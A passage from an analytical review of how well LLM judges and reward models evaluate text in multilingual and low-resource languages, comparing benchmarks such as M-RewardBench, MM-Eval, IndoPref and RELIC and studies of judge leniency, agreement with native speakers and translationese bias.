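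The smaller model's accuracy is also less even across languages. It averages 90.7% in German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese, which implies about 87.3% in the other 17 languages. The corresponding figures for Qwen3.6 are 91.3% and 90.6%. Zhang and colleagues don't list English scores, so their results don't show how far either model falls below its own accuracy in English.

Some of the improvement could come from newer models having seen the test prompts in training. M-RewardBench took its chat prompts from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two well-known English evaluations. *RewardBench 2* (2025), the English successor to RewardBench, used unseen human prompts, whereas most earlier tests reused existing ones. Having seen the prompts would raise scores in English too, but gaps between languages are harder to see as scores approach the maximum.

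### What a translated test can miss

M-RewardBench provides little evidence about low-resource languages because it hardly includes any. Apart from an odd entry for one of the Chinese scripts, all its languages are in classes 3 to 5. Gureja and colleagues label Greek, Hebrew, Indonesian, Korean, Romanian and Ukrainian as mid-resource and the rest as high-resource. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a test for judges that assess answers about images, uses the same languages but adds Bengali and Kazakh, because its developers consider none of the original languages low-resource.

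The translated pairs also don't test much of what a judge has to do in training. Google Translate produced both responses in each pair, so they often have similar fluency and translationese. They differ mainly in what the English originals said, such as a wrong sum or a dangerous instruction. A judge with a rough understanding of Hindi could get most of these pairs right without being able to tell good Hindi from bad. But in training, one Hindi answer from a chat model may be worse than another because it is clumsy or drifts into English, and a judge that misses this will reward it anyway.

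One part of M-RewardBench does compare wording, but only for German and Chinese. It contains pairs of translations to or from English that professional translators had rated. When one translation was rated the best of five and the other the worst, GPT-4o chose the better English-to-German version 95% of the time. When the ratings were closer, it did so only 61% of the time. Each figure comes from 100 pairs, so the second is imprecise. German is one of the best-resourced languages in the world, so a judge would presumably be worse at such distinctions in Yoruba.

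Preferences can also differ between cultures. The developers of M-RewardBench who speak Indonesian or Spanish judged 50 pairs and sometimes preferred the response that the English label had rejected. They say they didn't design the test to measure such differences. A judge that applied American preferences everywhere could therefore get a high score.

Translation can also make judges look worse than they are. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with NLLB, a weaker translation model, scores fell by 1–3 points. That drop is about as large as the remaining gap between English and other languages for the best judges, so part of that gap may be due to the translations. The problem would be worse in languages that translation systems handle badly, where a judge might fail because the translated test no longer makes sense.

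### Tests with less translation

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid these problems in *MM-Eval* by limiting translation and adding tasks specific to multilingual use. The main test has 4,981 pairs in 18 languages, including Swahili, Basque and Galician, though no part covers all 18. The table shows 2024 results for GPT-4o, used as a prompted judge, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier that had the best average of the 12 judges tested.

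| Part | Languages | What the judge compares | GPT-4o | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11 | Right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems | 82.9% | 74.6% |
| Chat | 7 | Replies that people wrote and ranked | 73.0% | 63.5% |
| Linguistics | 6 | Right and wrong answers about rhymes, homophones and alphabetical order | 87.1% | 77.5% |
| Language hallucination | 7 | Answers with and without stray foreign words | 69.2% | 83.7% |
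| Safety | 10 | Refusals and harmful answers | 37.6% | 81.7% |

Only part of MM-Eval was written directly in each language. The mathematics problems and the prompts about stray words were translated from English, though native speakers revised the prompts about stray words. The Safety part has a more serious flaw, because its harmful answers came from Google Translate while GPT-4o-mini wrote the refusals directly in each language. MM-Eval reports that the refusals were more fluent. A judge could therefore choose the refusal because it reads better, without noticing that the other answer is dangerous.

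GPT-4o's 38% on safety is well below chance, so it must have preferred the harmful answers. The score reflects a disagreement about what makes a good answer more than a failure to understand the language. M-RewardBench's human annotators had often made the same choice. Low averages on MM-Eval therefore aren't always evidence of weak language skills, although Son and colleagues do report significantly lower accuracy in low-resource languages on the Linguistics and Safety parts.

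A separate part of MM-Eval covers 122 languages, many more than any of the other tests. The judge scores a reading exercise and a scrambled version of it in each language. MM-Eval divides the difference between the two scores in each language by the largest difference in any language, then averages the results. An average of 1 means the judge separates good from bad equally well in every language. The pairs were deliberately kept easy to isolate the effect of language, so the result doesn't show how often a judge would choose the better of two plausible answers.

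MM-Eval has a clear advantage over a translated test in predicting how well a judge picks the best of several responses. Son and colleagues found that judges with higher MM-Eval scores tended to pick better responses, while scores on English and machine-translated tests had no significant relationship with the quality of the picks. They were evaluating their own test, but Gureja and colleagues also say it is unclear whether a high score on M-RewardBench leads to better trained models.

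*IndoPref* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) goes further in avoiding translation, but only for Indonesian. Native speakers supplied its 522 prompts, some of which were adapted from educational resources and websites. Five chat models answered each prompt, and two groups of native speakers rated the answers for relevance and fluency and picked a favourite. These judgments produced 4,099 preference pairs.

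Wiyono and colleagues tested 12 judges, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the native speakers on 74.3% of the pairs. Judges did best on open questions and creative writing, where many scored over 80%. They did worst on translation tasks, where half of them scored below 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 58%. When the researchers also translated the judging instructions into Indonesian, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less than half a point, but GPT-4.1 fell from 69.8% to 63.5%. So some of a judge's errors can come from the language of its instructions rather than from the answers.

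IndoPref does not show that judges are 15 points worse in Indonesian than in English, because it has no English version and choosing between two ordinary answers is difficult in any language. Each prompt has five answers, which make ten possible pairs. The test includes almost 80% of all such pairs, so many probably contain answers similar in quality. Disagreement among the native speakers is a less likely explanation for the low scores. On a measure of agreement similar to kappa, the two groups reached 0.97 for relevance and 0.86 for fluency, far higher than LuxIT's annotators. However, Wiyono and colleagues caution that they had few annotators, from a narrow section of the population.

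M-RewardBench ranks judges differently from MM-Eval and IndoPref, which is the clearest evidence against relying on it alone. Nemotron-Multilingual-49B beats Qwen3-14B by half a point on M-RewardBench but loses by 8 points on MM-Eval and 5 on IndoPref. A developer choosing between the two for Indonesian by M-RewardBench score would pick the weaker judge.

M-Prometheus-14B is a more extreme case. It scores almost the same on M-RewardBench as in English, but no better than chance on IndoPref. Miranda and colleagues used this model to rate teachers' data in six languages, including Indonesian. But the smaller 7B version scores 60% on IndoPref, so the 14B version may have had trouble with the test's format rather than the language. Miranda and colleagues also had the model rate single responses, which is a different task from the one in IndoPref.

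### Accuracy in low-resource languages

The best direct evidence for languages with less data comes from India. Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, tested two open classifiers with 8 and 3 billion parameters in Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. They machine-translated pairs from three English preference datasets, reviewed the translations by hand, and used 700 pairs per language and dataset. These are the accuracies before the researchers applied their remedy, which shows the reward model labelled examples from related languages:

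| Language | Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF), 8B / 3B | Helpful and harmless chat (HH-RLHF), 8B / 3B | Answers to questions (WebGPT), 8B / 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 54.3% / 53.2% | 50.3% / 51.2% | 51.7% / 54.6% |
| Santali | 43.8% / 51.9% | 61.0% / 56.4% | 45.9% / 53.3% |
| Manipuri | 47.9% / 53.7% | 59.3% / 51.1% | 48.9% / 46.5% |
| Odia | 62.5% / 52.3% | 50.1% / 56.2% | 53.2% / 54.8% |

The average accuracy is 52.7%. With 700 pairs, a judge guessing at random would score between 46.3% and 53.7% about 95% of the time, and 14 of the 24 results are in that range. Two are below it, meaning the judge preferred the worse answer slightly more often than chance would explain.

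In one example, a user asks how to hotwire a car. The 8B model ranked the safe answer higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it gave the safe answer a reward of −3.64 and the unsafe one −2.45. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the Bodo rewards imply a 77% probability that the unsafe answer is better.

The 8B model is the Skywork classifier that had the best average on MM-Eval in 2024. A reward model that does well on a multilingual test may still work poorly in a language the test leaves out.

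The low scores could have other causes. The pairs might be hard even in English, and Ghosal and colleagues don't list English or Hindi accuracies for comparison. But they show that the model clearly separates safe from unsafe answers in both languages, so the safety pairs can't be too difficult in themselves. Poor translation could also have blurred the differences between answers, but the remedy raised accuracy to between 58% and 78%, which would hardly be possible if the translated pairs had lost all meaning.

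The results are also erratic. On the chat pairs, the 8B model scored 61% in Santali but 50% in Odia, even though Odia has more digital text. The differences between these four languages are therefore less reliable than the overall finding that accuracy is low.

Ghosal and colleagues tested only small classifiers, and M-RewardBench suggests that these lose more accuracy outside English than generative judges do. A large chat model might judge Odia or Manipuri much better. RELIC is strong evidence that developers can't assume a popular open reward model will work in a low-resource language, but it doesn't rule out that another existing judge would.

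Developers also use reward models in languages where they haven't checked them. Zhang and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B to train models in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, and acknowledge that they didn't directly measure how well it ranks answers in each language. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an unreleased reward-model study with 98,744 pairs in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam, but the labels came from Google's Gemini Flash. As with BhashaKritika's quality classifier, accuracy on these pairs would measure only agreement with Gemini.

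RewardBench, M-RewardBench, the main part of MM-Eval and IndoPref together cover 30 languages, and RELIC adds four. By comparison, Joshi and colleagues classified about 2,500 languages. Swahili is the only one of the 34 tested languages from sub-Saharan Africa. None of these tests gives a pairwise accuracy for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo, Zulu, Amharic, Lao, Burmese, Khmer, Assamese, Luxembourgish, Irish, Maltese or Welsh, or for any indigenous language of the Americas.

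## Do LLM judges agree with native speakers?

In the few low-resource languages where researchers have compared LLM judges with native speakers, agreement is moderate at best. In Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, judges and speakers agreed least on whether the language was correct, the question on which a developer would most like help.

Some widely cited figures measure whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same content in different languages, not whether it agrees with native speakers. Researchers can test consistency across languages using translated data, without native speakers, so it is cheaper to study. But it is only an indirect sign of quality, because a judge that approves every answer is perfectly consistent.

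### The same content in different languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models as judges: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, which was trained specifically for multilingual use. They used five datasets that each contain the same items in several languages and together cover 25 languages. The tasks were reading questions, mathematics, translation, summarisation and dialogue. In each language, the judge either decided whether an answer was correct or gave it a mark from 1 to 5. Every answer was the dataset's own reference answer, so a perfect judge would have passed them all.

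Fu and Liu measured consistency by treating each language as a separate rater and calculating Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Their abstract gives an average of about 0.3, but the 50 values in their results average 0.21. GPT-4o averages 0.29, and every other model averages below 0.25. Judges were more consistent when they chose between "correct" and "incorrect" (0.24) than when they gave marks (0.17).

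These numbers look alarming, but kappa tends to be low when nearly all verdicts are the same, as they should be in this test. The pass rates and kappas together imply how often a judge gave the same verdict in two languages:

| Judge and task | Reference answers passed | Kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading questions | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, reading questions | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
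| GPT-4o, mathematics | 85.0% | 0.24 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3, reading questions | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% |
| Llama 3.3, translation | 53.6% | 0.15 | 58% |

GPT-3.5 has a kappa of only 0.14 on reading questions, although it changed its verdict just 4% of the time. GPT-4o has the highest kappa in the study, 0.54 on summaries, yet it changed its verdict about five times as often as GPT-3.5. Unlike GPT-3.5, Llama 3.3 is inconsistent, changing its verdict on reading questions 31% of the time.

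Some of the changes may be justified. Fu and Liu assume that the reference answers are equally good in every language, but they didn't have native speakers check this. If a Thai summary is worse than its English counterpart, a good judge should rate it lower.

Fu and Liu also compared each judge's English verdicts with its verdicts in each other language. On reading questions, kappa with English was between 0.30 and 0.61 for Spanish and German. In mathematics it fell as low as 0.002 for Telugu, which means the English and Telugu verdicts agreed barely more often than they would by chance. They conclude that judges are least reliable in low-resource languages.

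The evidence for this is limited. Telugu, Swahili and Bengali appear only in the mathematics task, where judges were less consistent with their English verdicts overall, so a judge's weakness in Telugu is hard to separate from its weakness in mathematics. Fu and Liu suspect that Aya Expanse did badly on this task because its developers didn't focus on mathematics. They also count Arabic as low-resource, whereas Burkert and colleagues place it in their top tier.

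Larger model size and multilingual training didn't reliably help. Qwen 2.5 didn't improve steadily between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and Aya Expanse was no more consistent than the general models. Asking GPT-4o to explain its mark raised kappa on reading questions slightly, from 0.25 to 0.32.

The larger limitation is that the test contains only correct answers. A judge that passed everything would look perfect but be useless as a filter. Fu and Liu's results can therefore show only that a judge is unreliable.

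### The same content with different instructions

A judge's verdict also depends on how the developer words the prompt. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) compared nine ways of prompting four open-weight judges across 27 languages, 18 of which they class as low-resource, including Yoruba, Igbo, Zulu and Wolof. The judges gave more than a million scores from 1 to 5, mostly to human-written reference texts.

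The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation in marks and the choice of prompt for 1.2%. The particular combination of judge and prompt accounted for another 5.6%, so a prompt that raises one judge's marks may lower another's. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average mark by 0.83 and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. In the worst case, the marks for Yoruba dropped by 2.16 points on a scale that spans only four points.

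Gemma's gain is probably weak evidence about the effect of translating instructions. With the basic English prompt, it scored reference answers at an average of only 2.29, far below the other judges, but its scores under every other prompt were in the normal range. Almost any change to the basic prompt might have raised its scores.

Mehrabi and colleagues also ranked the prompts by the marks each judge gave when using them, and checked whether the judges' rankings matched. For translation, the average correlation between two judges' rankings was 0.46 in high-resource languages and 0.04 in low-resource ones. These rankings depend on small differences, because reference translations averaged above 4.5 whichever prompt was used. Still, a developer has little reason to expect a prompt that worked well in English, or with another judge, to have the same effect in Yoruba.

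The study also compares the judges' ratings with human ones. Telling the judge to act as an expert evaluator gave the highest overall correlation, 0.48. That figure combines translations in African languages with two English datasets, so it doesn't measure the judges' agreement with people in the African languages alone.

### What happened in Bashkir

Arabov and Khaybullina (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, made a direct comparison with native speakers of Bashkir, which they call low-resource because it has little machine-readable text and few annotated datasets. They adapted six models (82 million to 8 billion parameters) to Bashkir and used them to generate texts. Three native speakers then rated 100 of these texts from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence and language correctness.

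Three open judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters marked the texts on the same criteria. One was M-Prometheus-7B, the smaller version of the judge that did no better than chance on IndoPref. The table compares the judges' average marks with those of the native speakers. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that, like kappa, is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

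| Criterion | Correlation between judges and speakers | Speakers' averages for the six models | Judges' averages for the six models | Agreement among speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.46 | 1.16 to 2.94 | 2.13 to 2.89 | 0.77 |
| Coherence | 0.33 | 1.22 to 3.09 | 1.89 to 2.44 | 0.69 |
| Language correctness | 0.16 | 1.70 to 3.82 | 2.16 to 2.66 | 0.77 |

The correlations for grammar and coherence are moderate and very unlikely to be due to chance. The correlation for language correctness is not statistically significant, because one at least this strong would turn up about 11% of the time even if the judges had no ability on this criterion.

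The native speakers saw large differences in language correctness that the judges mostly missed. They gave YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, a model trained mainly for Russian, an average of 3.82, and GPT-2 base, a small model from 2019, only 2.33. The judges rated GPT-2 base slightly higher, at 2.66 against 2.56. A developer using the judges to choose a teacher for synthetic data could have picked a model that native speakers consider far worse.

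With 100 texts, the exact order of the criteria is uncertain. The true correlation for language correctness could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.35, so the judges may be no worse at assessing it than at assessing coherence. The gap between language correctness and grammar is less likely to be due to chance, but it is slightly odd because both criteria concern the language. Arabov and Khaybullina describe language correctness as fluency, which would include more than following grammatical rules.

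They also had the judges compare texts in pairs, and warn that this produced the wrong order. Mistral-7B won 53% of its comparisons and YandexGPT 44%, although native speakers preferred YandexGPT on all three criteria. But neither model lost a comparison, so the judges never preferred Mistral to YandexGPT directly. Mistral won more often because it had fewer ties. The judges often failed to distinguish between the leading models, declaring ties in about half of their comparisons. They did reliably reject the weakest models, so they might be useful for a filter that only had to remove very bad Bashkir.

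### A panel that agreed with people equally well in every tier

M-GATE, the test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, seems to contradict the Bashkir result. Burkert and colleagues used three low-cost models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to judge translations. They compared the models' average score with the average score from three professional linguists on 300 examples. The correlation was 0.80 for high-resource languages, 0.77 for the middle tier and 0.78 for low-resource languages, including Assamese, Tigrinya and Dzongkha.

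However, neither the judges nor the linguists read any Dzongkha. A model translated an English sentence into Dzongkha and then back into English. The judges compared the two English sentences and scored how much of the meaning was preserved. The three linguists, all native speakers of English, did the same. The figure of 0.78 therefore measures agreement on English text that has been translated into a low-resource language and back. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge this. They chose the method because they considered judges unreliable when reading such languages directly, and they cite Fu and Liu as evidence.

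This difference can explain most of the apparent conflict, though the studies also differ in other ways. Averaging scores across a panel raises agreement because it cancels out some of the individual raters' errors. In M-GATE, a single judge and a single linguist correlated at only about 0.65, compared with 0.78 for the judges' average and the linguists' average. But panels can't account for the gap between the studies, because Arabov and Khaybullina also averaged three judges and three people.

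Averaging judges' scores helps less when the judges share the same weakness. M-GATE's judges correlated with each other at 0.83, well above their correlation with individual linguists, so they must have made some of the same mistakes. Fu and Liu recommend a majority vote among three open models. The vote was usually more consistent across languages than the worst of the three, but it was more consistent than the best in only two out of ten cases. A developer who knows which judge is best may do better to use it alone.

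It is also easier to agree about texts that differ widely in quality. Burkert and colleagues selected equal numbers of examples from four bands of the judges' scores, although most round trips score near the top. This probably raised the correlation, because ordinary samples contain fewer obvious failures, though they describe it as a more stringent test. But the Bashkir texts varied a lot too, and the native speakers' averages were most spread out on language correctness, the criterion where the judges did worst. The Bashkir speakers were also no less reliable as raters than the linguists in M-GATE, who had an alpha of 0.69 among themselves.

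The choice of judges is a more plausible explanation. M-GATE used commercial models, while the Bashkir study used small open ones that Arabov and Khaybullina say were trained mostly on Russian and English. A stronger judge might have agreed more with the Bashkir speakers. M-GATE's grammar test offers some support for this, since models that were near chance on deliberately tricky sentences scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on ordinary ones (0 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But neither study had a strong judge rate Bashkir text.

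The studies also measured different qualities. Burkert and colleagues told their judges to score meaning and ignore wording and style. Round trips, like the back-translation checks on synthetic data, are therefore a reasonable way to check whether a model preserves meaning in a language that no available judge reads well, although errors in the two directions can cancel out. They don't show whether a native speaker would find the text natural.

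### Too strict or too lenient?

The evidence is mixed on whether judges err in a predictable direction, which a developer could correct for. In their survey of research on LLM judges, Doğruöz and colleagues describe work by Hada and colleagues (2024) on GPT-4 in nine languages. When human raters disagreed, GPT-4 tended to give the higher score, especially in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts.

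In Updesh, by contrast, GPT-4o was stricter about fluency than native speakers. In LuxIT, the judge's average mark for language was close to the native speakers' average, but it picked out different texts. The Bashkir judges gave the worst models higher marks than native speakers did and the best model lower marks, so subtracting a fixed amount from their marks wouldn't have helped.

According to the same survey, Watts and colleagues (2024) found that LLM judges agreed less with people when scoring single answers, particularly in Bengali and Odia. They also agreed less about answers that required knowledge of the local culture. A judge that has passed a test on grammar may therefore still misjudge whether advice suits its readers.

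### How often do researchers check?

Since agreement varies so much with the language, judge and criterion, the obvious precaution is to compare a judge with native speakers before using it. Doğruöz and colleagues examined how often researchers do this. Among 650 papers on LLM judges, they found 33 on multilingual or low-resource judging. In 23 of these, researchers compared the judge with human ratings or known correct labels in at least one language. In two, they tested only whether the judge was consistent, and the other eight included no check.

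Researchers may check a judge in only some of the languages it scores. In one of the 23 papers, they built a judge for dialogues in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Three of the eight papers without a check used judges on low-resource languages. In one, GPT-4o was the only judge of Nepali texts, which the researchers justified by citing earlier work on its language coverage. In another, three commercial models marked answers in Yoruba.

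Researchers also tend to choose from a narrow range of judges. GPT models appear in 26 of the 33 papers. Fifteen papers rely on a single family of models, and ten of those use only GPT. Only one paper combines the verdicts of several judges into a single result. If GPT models consistently misjudge some feature of Nepali, the same error would appear in much of this literature.

Many languages are missing from the surveyed papers. The survey counts classes 0 to 3 in Joshi and colleagues' classification as low-resource, and 19 of the papers cover at least one such language. Without class 3, which includes fairly well-supported languages such as Indonesian, the number falls to 13. The only sub-Saharan African languages covered are Swahili, Yoruba and Maasai, and no paper covers an indigenous language of the Americas or the Pacific Islands.

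Doğruöz and colleagues searched only the titles and abstracts of one archive, as it stood in November 2025, for terms such as "low-resource" and "multilingual". They would have missed a paper that mentioned only a specific language, such as Hausa, and everything published in 2026. The true number of papers is therefore higher than 33, but this is unlikely to change the finding that checks often leave out the languages that most need them.

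A small check can be useful. In Bashkir, three people rating 100 texts were enough to show that the judges couldn't tell a good model from a poor one on language correctness. This takes far less work than writing or filtering a training set by hand. Finding three qualified raters may still be difficult in a small language, so some researchers have looked for a substitute.

### Can damaged text replace human ratings?

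Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, tried to test evaluation methods without human ratings by deliberately making good texts worse. They tested automatic metrics such as ChrF and COMET, a model trained to score translations, and not LLM judges. But the idea could apply to a judge as well, since a good judge should also give lower marks to worse texts. It works in three steps:

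1. An LLM takes a reference text and rewrites it at a chosen level of damage, from 0 (a paraphrase with the same meaning) to 5 (severe invention).
2. Each metric scores the damaged texts against the original.
3. The researchers calculate how closely the metric's scores follow the levels of damage. A good metric should give its highest scores at level 0 and its lowest at level 5.

Researchers tested whether damaged texts can stand in for human ratings, using datasets that already had such ratings. They ranked the metrics by how well each tracked the level of damage, ranked them again by how well each tracked human judgments, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation near 1 means that a developer could have chosen a metric using the damaged texts, without human raters.

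For answers to questions in Czech, the correlation was between 0.78 and 0.96, depending on which LLM damaged the text and whether its prompt included examples. For translation, it was mostly much lower. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.54 for English to Hausa and from 0.45 to 0.52 for Xhosa to Zulu when two Llama models damaged the text. Eigler and colleagues attribute the weak results in these languages to the LLMs' limited command of them. A model that writes poor Hausa can't damage a Hausa text by a controlled amount. For example, it might introduce errors into what should be a harmless paraphrase, so that a text labelled 0 is no better than one labelled 2.

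This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because English to Czech did just as badly, at 0.28 to 0.49, although the same models had done well with Czech answers. Eigler and colleagues suggest that the English–Czech translation systems were all so good that they were hard to rank. They also argue that translations into lower-resource languages vary more in quality, which should make metrics easier to tell apart. If so, this should have been easier for Hausa and Zulu than for Czech, yet the scores were about the same, which would support their view that the LLMs struggled with Hausa and Zulu. Czech to Ukrainian reached 0.79 to 0.95, partly because one family of metrics discarded Cyrillic letters and was easy to identify as bad.

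The method also tests only one kind of error. The LLM damages the meaning of a text, so a metric or judge could score well by detecting invented facts while missing clumsy or incorrect wording. Someone could ask an LLM to damage the wording instead, but it would need to predict which Hausa phrases a native speaker would reject. Eigler and colleagues acknowledge that a new language may still need a small set of human ratings to confirm that the method works.

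## Why do judges misjudge text in low-resource languages?

A judge that only partly understands a language will miss faults and rely on what it recognises, such as familiar wording. Most of the errors researchers have traced fit this explanation, although much of the evidence comes from languages with a fair amount of data. Pairwise accuracy can hide some of these errors, and in African languages a model's confidence is a weak indicator of whether it is wrong.

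### Bad answers score higher outside English

You might expect judges to give lower scores in languages they know less well, but *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* reports the opposite. The researchers took 400 of the worse answers from RewardBench's preference pairs, in English and 22 other languages, and had eight judges score each one on its own. Four were prompted chat models that gave marks from 1 to 5. The other four were reward models, whose scores the researchers standardised to make them comparable. These are some of the averages:

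| Language | Prompted judges (1 to 5) | Reward models (standardised) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The prompted judges' average scores for Hindi and Italian differ by half a point, although the answers have the same content. With the reward models, languages with less text in Common Crawl tend to score higher (the rank correlation between a language's score and its share of Common Crawl is −0.81). Two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern, with differences of 0.55 to 1.28 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages.

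Some of the shift in the prompted judges' marks may come from their instructions, which the researchers translated into each language. Mehrabi and colleagues found that translating the instructions alone could change a judge's marks considerably. The reward models received no instructions, so translated instructions can't explain their scores.

The amount of data is probably not the only cause either. Indonesian is only in class 3, but the reward models gave only English lower scores. Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet, unlike the four languages they scored highest (Greek, Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi).

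The study covers only M-RewardBench's languages, so it doesn't test whether the trend continues in Yoruba or Lao. In Updesh, GPT-4o rated fluency more strictly than native speakers did, so judges aren't always lenient, even in Indian languages.

### How one threshold treats languages differently

A judge that adds the same amount to every Ukrainian answer's score keeps its pairwise accuracy on Ukrainian answers. But the extra points matter when a developer uses one cut-off score for all languages, as developers often do in data filters and safety filters. During reinforcement learning, the extra points could also reward a model for switching to Ukrainian.

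*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* measures the effect by setting a single cut-off at each judge's median score, so that about half of all answers pass, and comparing the share that passes in each language. On the harder chat questions, the pass rates of the most and least favoured languages differed by 43 percentage points, averaged over the four reward models.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of these reward models, scored 23% of the worse answers to safety prompts above the cut-off in English and 67% in Ukrainian. Its pairwise accuracy on the same prompts was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, so a developer who checked only accuracy would see a small difference. In one example, a user asks why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse answer accepts the premise. The model ranked this answer below the better one in both languages, but scored it −4.51 in English, below the cut-off,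 and 3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

A real filter would probably be stricter than one that passes half of all bad answers. A higher cut-off would pass fewer bad answers in every language and would probably narrow the gap in percentage points.

### Is the judge generous, or does it miss the faults?

The researchers interpret the higher scores as a shift in the judge's scale, meaning that it scores good and bad answers alike higher. However, they analysed only the worse answer in each pair. A judge that reads Hindi less well may score a bad Hindi answer higher because it misses the faults, without scoring good answers higher.

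Several of the study's other results suggest this is part of the explanation. A constant shift would leave pairwise accuracy unchanged, but on chat questions Skywork-Reward-Llama's accuracy fell from 99% in English to 83% in Hindi and 74% in Hebrew. Only one of the eight judges averaged above 90%, and another scored 56% on Hebrew chat, although the researchers describe accuracy as uniformly high. The reward models' scores were also less spread out in Hindi, Persian and Turkish than in English, as they would be if the judges distinguished less between answers. The Bashkir judges also underestimated the difference between good and bad models.

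The right way to correct the scores depends on why they are too high. If the judge adds a point to every Hindi answer, the developer can subtract it. If it fails to detect faults, a stricter cut-off for Hindi will remove more bad answers but also more good ones. Comparing scores for the better answers across languages would help to tell these explanations apart.

### How much does uncertainty explain?

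*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* proposes that judges hold text to a lower standard when they are less certain what good writing looks like. It divides a score into four parts:

score = content + β × uncertainty + language offset + noise

The content term is the score the answer would get if language didn't matter. Uncertainty is how unlikely the answer's wording is according to the underlying language model, and β is how much each unit of uncertainty changes the score. The language offset is a constant for each language that covers any systematic difference the other terms don't explain, so finding an offset doesn't reveal its cause.

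Reward models gave higher scores to languages with more surprising text, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But the researchers added up surprise over all the tokens in an answer, and models split less familiar languages into more tokens. For one Llama-based reward model, the average total was 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, while the average per token was nearly equal (34.0 and 33.5). The totals therefore mostly reflect the number of tokens, and a reward model that favoured longer sequences could produce the same correlation.

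The researchers argue that dividing by the number of tokens would hide the uncertainty they want to measure. But the averages per token are also implausibly high, which suggests a problem with the calculation. A model guessing at random among Llama's roughly 128,000 possible tokens would average only about 12.

Other measures better support a link with uncertainty. For the Qwen and Llama judges, the researchers sampled five written judgments per answer and measured how much they varied in meaning. The judges gave higher marks in languages where their judgments varied more, with rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.65.

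Uncertainty doesn't explain everything. Even after the researchers accounted for surprise, an answer's language helped to predict its score in 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and task. Language typically explained about another 3% of the variation in scores, and at most 19%. Most of the variation comes from the answers themselves.

They also compared answers within each language. If uncertainty alone raised scores, the more surprising Hindi answers should score higher than the less surprising ones. The more surprising answers often did score higher on safety and reasoning questions, but they mostly scored lower on chat questions. Judges' leniency towards a whole language apparently doesn't extend to unusual wording within it.

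### Separate thresholds for each language

A developer can correct for the offset by subtracting a language's average deviation from each of its scores, which is equivalent to using a separate cut-off for each language. This correction reduced the average gap between the most and least favoured languages from 33.4 percentage points to 11.6. The average reduction across the 16 combinations was 61%.

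The researchers tested the corrections on the same answers they used to calculate them, so a developer would probably see a smaller improvement on new text. Some of the remaining 11.6-point gap must be due to chance, though, because there were only 100 answers per language and task, and the gap is between the two most extreme of 23 languages.

Setting a separate cut-off for each language can't correct a judge that scores some answers too high and others too low in the same language. It also requires sample scores for each language and a program to identify the language, and that program fails on mixed-language text.

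### Do judges prefer translated text?

A judge may favour translationese even when it compares two answers in the same language. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, tested this by pairing each reference text with a version that NLLB, a translation model, had translated into another language and back. The texts in each pair differed in length by at most 5%, and the judge saw each pair in both orders.

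Their measure of bias is the share of verdicts that favour the machine version, counting only pairs where the judge made the same choice in both orders. They found that GPT-4o's bias rose as a language's resources fell. In a harder version of the test, they also added a factual or logical error to the machine text, so that a perfect judge would score 0. The table shows results on Aya, a dataset of questions and answers, for a Qwen3 model before and after two kinds of training:

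| Languages | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | DIBJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Mid-resource | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Low-resource (classes 0 to 2) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Zulu | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Yoruba | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

These results show a serious weakness, but they don't show that judges prefer translated text overall. Every figure is below 0.5, so the judge chose the reference text more often than the machine version. A judge that couldn't read Yoruba would score about 0.5, so 0.47 looks more like guessing than a preference for translationese. The added errors make the results harder to interpret, since a judge can choose the machine text because it prefers the wording or because it misses the error. On some tests, the reference was a human translation from English, which makes it a poor example of native writing.

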